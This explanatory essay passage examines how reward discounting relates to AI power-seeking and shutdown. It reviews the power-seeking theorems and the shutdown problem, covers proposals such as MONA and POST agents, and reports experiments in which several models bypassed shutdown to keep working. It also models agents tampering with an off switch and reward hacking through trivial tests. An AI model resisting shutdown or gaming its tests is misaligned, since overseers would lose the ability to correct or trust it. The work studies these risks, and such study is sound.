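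Of the 30 models compared, only frontier models such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the earlier payment at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away. The poor results elsewhere therefore show a failure to apply the deadline rather than impatience.

The researchers also shifted the 4-billion-parameter model's answers without retraining it, by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. This multiplied its odds of choosing a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions made its writing worse.

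None of these results shows which γ was used in training, because γ discounts rewards over tokens within an episode, while the survey questions are about money over days or years. A γ of 0.999 reduces a reward 1,000 tokens away to 37 per cent of its value, even if the model writes those tokens in a few seconds. A model trained with γ = 1 can receive its full reward for recommending taking money now, if the verifier counts that answer as correct. Training a model to keep its reasoning short also does not directly train it to prefer $50 today to $100 next year.

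Training with a lower discount factor γ could still affect a model's answers about money indirectly. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different values of γ and giving them all the same survey. Ayoub and colleagues varied γ but measured only accuracy and length, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues surveyed models that others had already trained.

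## Patience, resource acquisition and shutdown

An agent that counts distant rewards has more to lose from being shut down than one that counts only near-term rewards. It may also gain more from money, computing power and other resources, because it counts the rewards they bring over a longer period. Some researchers expect agents with very different goals to avoid shutdown and acquire resources for this reason, an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence.

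### Power as average attainable reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from state s under one reward function. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step and keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

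For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or walk down a one-step corridor to nine rooms, choose one and stay there forever. The reward in each state, including being off, is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 0.5, the expected value of one such number, while the corridor has a power of 0.9, the expected value of the highest of nine.

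Whether the agent avoids the off state depends on the discount factor γ. With γ near 0, the agent only compares being off with being in the corridor, so it switches itself off half the time. With γ near 1, it gives the corridor's rewards little weight, so it switches itself off only if the off state has the highest reward of the ten states where it could end up. For a corridor of L steps, switching off is optimal with probability 0.5 − 0.4γᴸ.

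| γ | Chance that switching off is best, 1-step corridor | Chance that switching off is best, 100-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 14% |
| near 1 | 10% | 10% |

As with Blackwell optimality, no single γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for every problem.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require rewards to be random in this way. They define an action as one that "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments of its rewards among the states favour that action as favour the alternative. For example, suppose a patient agent receives 1 per step while it is off and 0 everywhere else. It switches itself off, but if we move the 1 to any of the nine rooms, it stays on.

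One of their results holds for every γ, but it requires the options after one action to include a copy of the options after the other, with only the names of the states changed. The corridor prevents this match because switching off has no corridor. Another result covers agents that maximise average reward, for which only long-run outcomes matter. It implies that most reward functions lead such an agent to avoid any particular state it can never leave, such as being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes reachable.

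However, an action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with γ = 1 and random rewards. One action leads to a power of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds of them.

All of these results are about optimal policies in finite MDPs, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, and that they tend to do so at the expense of other agents. They don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes power away from others.

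### What counting reward functions can show

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. That fear is justified only if agents want power so strongly that they would accept a catastrophe to get it. An agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just well placed to achieve its goals, which could include helping people.

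He mainly objects that counting reassigned rewards is weak evidence of how a real agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who would rob her, but that doesn't make it likely that the first person could have turned out this way. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most reassignments produce a criminal, but the original person is no more dangerous.

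Thorstad also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If a very patient nine-room agent could choose among 100 dream states, each with its own random reward, it would enter Dreamland about 92 per cent of the time. The original argument relied on the number of states to predict what the agent will do. That number no longer predicts the agent's behaviour if the agent values all the dream states alike, as one could argue a sensible agent would.

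Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the main objection. They wrote that designers try to choose good reward functions, so not all reassignments are equally likely in practice, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and requires only a decision rule that someone can redirect by changing a parameter. For example, a rule might choose A when its parameter, a whole number from 1 to 6, is 1 and choose B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because changing a parameter can't redirect it.

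This extension answers the complaint that real agents aren't optimal. But it still counts settings without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one, so Thorstad's main objection stands. The theorems show that many possible goals give a patient agent a reason to stay switched on. Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires evidence about which goals training produces.

### Three theorems about the off switch

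Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, starts from an agent's preferences instead of a count of reward functions. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard:

1. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press. An agent that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause one.
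2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later. The more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

The first theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by tampering with the button and has no aversion to tampering itself. The second assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that if it is indifferent between two outcomes, any improvement to one breaks the tie. Suppose an agent can live a short or a long life and discover from zero to five facts in either. If it always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

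The third theorem makes tampering costly. Suppose that an agent prefers rewards of 4 and then 7 to rewards of 5 and then 5, and prefers 5 and then 5 to 6 and then 3. Both preferences mean that it would give up 1 now for 2 at the next step, which a discounting agent does if γ is above 0.5. Now compare 5 and then 5 with 5 and then shutdown:

- If the agent prefers to continue, then it also prefers 4 and then 7 to 5 and then shutdown. It would give up 1 now to prevent the shutdown.
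- If it prefers to shut down, then it also prefers 5 and then shutdown to 6 and then 3. It would give up 1 now to bring the shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both of these hold.

Complete preferences leave no other possibility, so the agent has a reason to interfere in every case. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it accepts, and if γ rises to 0.9, it would give up a reward of as much as 1.8 now for the same reward of 2 one step later. Thornley gives an example in which an agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. This takes little patience, since any γ above about 0.495 is enough for a discounting agent. Yet if the agent doesn't mind shutdown in itself, it would give up all 50 facts to avoid being shut down before it can discover the 101.

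γ has a much larger effect when a longer future is at stake. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down by its operators just before step 10. If it survives, it runs for ever. Tampering with the button now would reduce the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, so tampering is worth 0.8 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) to the agent.

| γ | Most the agent would give up now to tamper | What it does if tampering costs 5 |
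|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | leaves the button alone |
| 0.99 | 72 | tampers |

If the agent expected a reward of −1 per step from step 10 on, it would give up the same amounts of reward to make shutdown likely when it would otherwise be unlikely. Schmidhuber's undiscounted lifetime objective creates the same two incentives.

Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by discounting their rewards. In the example, a safeguard would deter the agent with γ = 0.9 if tampering meant giving up more than 2.8 in reward. For the agent with γ = 0.99, the loss would have to exceed 72. But the impatient agent would also turn down worthwhile projects whose rewards come late. Thornley calls the approach promising and says the key question is whether people can always make tampering require a larger sacrifice of reward than the agent would accept.

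He is more doubtful about training agents to dislike tampering. An agent might learn not to block the button in the ways its trainers tested, but still try to talk people out of pressing it. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity, and a patient agent will give up more to take one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to shut down gives the agent information about the risk of continuing. Suppose an agent values continuing at 100 and a catastrophe at −10,000. If it thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance, continuing is worth 90. If an urgent request from its operators raises that estimate to 2 per cent, continuing is worth −100, and the agent prefers to shut down. The agent may also care about respecting the request itself. If so, it doesn't meet the first theorem's assumption that it is indifferent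 to tampering.

This reply works if the agent cares enough about catastrophes or about what people want. Thorstad thinks that even an imperfectly aligned agent probably would, and he compares such an agent to his dog, which doesn't always obey but won't eat him. Thornley wants a safeguard for agents that might not care enough. The theorems can't settle this disagreement because they don't specify the agent's goals.

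### Ending the horizon with the episode

One way to limit an agent's interest in the future is to count only the rewards in the current episode. If an episode lasts eight hours, the agent has no reason to give up any reward to avoid being shut down afterwards. Money or influence that it could use only after the eighth hour is worth nothing to it. It can still plan carefully within the episode, and its preferences are time-consistent because the end time is fixed.

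In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) present what they describe as the first algorithm they know of for a generally intelligent agent that doesn't seek arbitrary power. They also describe it as an exception to instrumental convergence. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies in the long run as the agent gains experience, so the agent could still behave ambitiously early on.

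If an agent's objective counts only rewards within an episode, its designer gives up any plan whose benefits arrive later. For example, if an agent designs a bridge in an eight-hour episode, its reward doesn't depend on whether the bridge is actually still standing a year later. The person who scores the design has to estimate during the episode whether the bridge will last.

An episodic objective is safe only if the agent can't raise its reward within the episode by acquiring power outside it. If the agent could send a message that led someone to threaten the scorer before the episode ended, it would have a reason to seek such power. The agent's learned model also has to be right about this, since an agent that wrongly expected outside influence to raise its reward in time would seek it anyway.

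A finite horizon also doesn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown during an episode. After three hours, the agent in the example still expects to receive 5 more in reward, so it would give up almost that much to keep running. It would also have a reason to postpone the end of the episode if it could.

### Approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shortens the horizon further. Training rewards each action for the approval it receives at the time and ignores what the action leads to later. The agent is short-sighted, but the overseer giving approval can consider long-term consequences.

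The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several steps to earn reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, receiving a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The program passes 60 per cent of the time when the tests are thorough and every time when they are trivial. With γ = 1, the expected return is therefore 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so ordinary training would teach the model to write trivial tests.

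Suppose an overseer scores the tests before the model writes the program, giving 0.9 to thorough tests and 0.2 to trivial ones. If this score is the model's only reward for writing tests, it learns to write thorough ones. Making the tests easier for the program to pass no longer earns it anything at that step.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on agents that wrote programs and their tests, handled loan applications, or moved around simple grid worlds. They conclude that it can mitigate multi-step reward hacking.

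An agent trained this way resembles Knox and Stone's robot with γ = 0, which reached its goal because the trainer did the planning. It also has the same weakness. If the agent finds a good plan but the overseer sees no point in its first step, training discourages that step.

The method relies on the overseer judging each step well. An agent can still learn to write tests that only look thorough, because it can earn undeserved approval for them in a single step. The overseer also has to give its approval before the outcome is known. If it revised the score for the tests after seeing the program pass, later results would again influence the earlier action.

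### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) keeps the horizon unchanged but drops the assumption of complete preferences, which two of his theorems require. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. The agent may prefer a long life with ten paperclips to an equally long one with five, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips each contains. In practice, this means it chooses between them at random.

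It might seem that such an agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so it really chooses between gambles that include both short and long lives. In one example, the agent makes paperclips and can allow a shutdown or pay one paperclip to resist it:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
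|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether the life is short or long, so the POST agent allows it.

Thornley compares this to a wheel that picks your ice cream flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to make a later shutdown more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality.

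A neutral agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Under some further assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent adds up an option's value over each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar counts equally whether the agent runs for one step or two, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

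But with equal scales, the agent would invest even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving to collect the $3. The designer therefore has to choose how much each length of life counts. These scales play a similar role to the fixed discount factor that made an earlier agent see no benefit in a life-extending repair. Neither agent takes its own survival into account, and here that keeps the agent from resisting shutdown.

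A neutral agent performs worse when a longer life would be useful. Thorstad describes a grid world in which an agent has two steps to collect coins, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do so even if the longer life offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and questions whether it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious problem.

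The safety result depends on resistance leaving the agent worse off for every length of life. Thornley argues that resisting almost always uses up time or energy the agent could have spent on its goals. One exception he discusses is an agent that blocks the button by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of it. Another is an agent that treats a successful attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful. If that evidence led it to expect 10 paperclips in a long life after resisting, but only 3 after allowing shutdown, neutrality would no longer lead it to allow shutdown.

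Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would barely try. In his example, trying raises its chance of avoiding the early shutdown from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. This seems plausible, but it depends on how the agent interprets its own success, which is hard to check.

### What a short training horizon leaves open

All three proposals depend on training the agent to have the intended objective, and a short horizon in training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Suppose we train an agent on ten-step episodes in which nothing it does affects later episodes. An agent that cares only about the current episode and one that cares about all future reward would behave identically, so training can't favour one over the other. After training, each might have to choose between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 3 now followed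 by 1 on each of 100 steps after the episode ends. The first agent would choose the 5, and the second would choose the other option.

Agents sometimes learn goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to learn to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This example concerns what the agent valued and doesn't show that agents learn longer horizons than the ones used in training.

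Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a more general argument in 2023, which Thorstad analyses. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training. They then consider a reward function under which the agent chooses to shut down in a new situation. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely reward function. If γ is high enough, the agent with the swapped rewards avoids shutdown. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

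Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a good reason to expect some lessons to carry over to new situations, but it doesn't tell us how far ahead the agent will look. A language model trained on short tasks has also read a lot about people's long-term plans, and it could generalise from the tasks or from the reading.

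There is some evidence that training can produce neutrality in small agents. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents in grid worlds for varying how long they ran, and that the agents learned to vary it while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. It is much harder to say whether the same training would work on a language model with broad knowledge of the world.

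Recent experiments on shutdown don't isolate the effect of the horizon either. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

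These results don't show that the models were patient. The shutdown interrupted a task the models had been asked to finish, so even an agent that cared only about the current episode would have had a reason to resist. Thorstad also doesn't link the results to any discount factor used in training.
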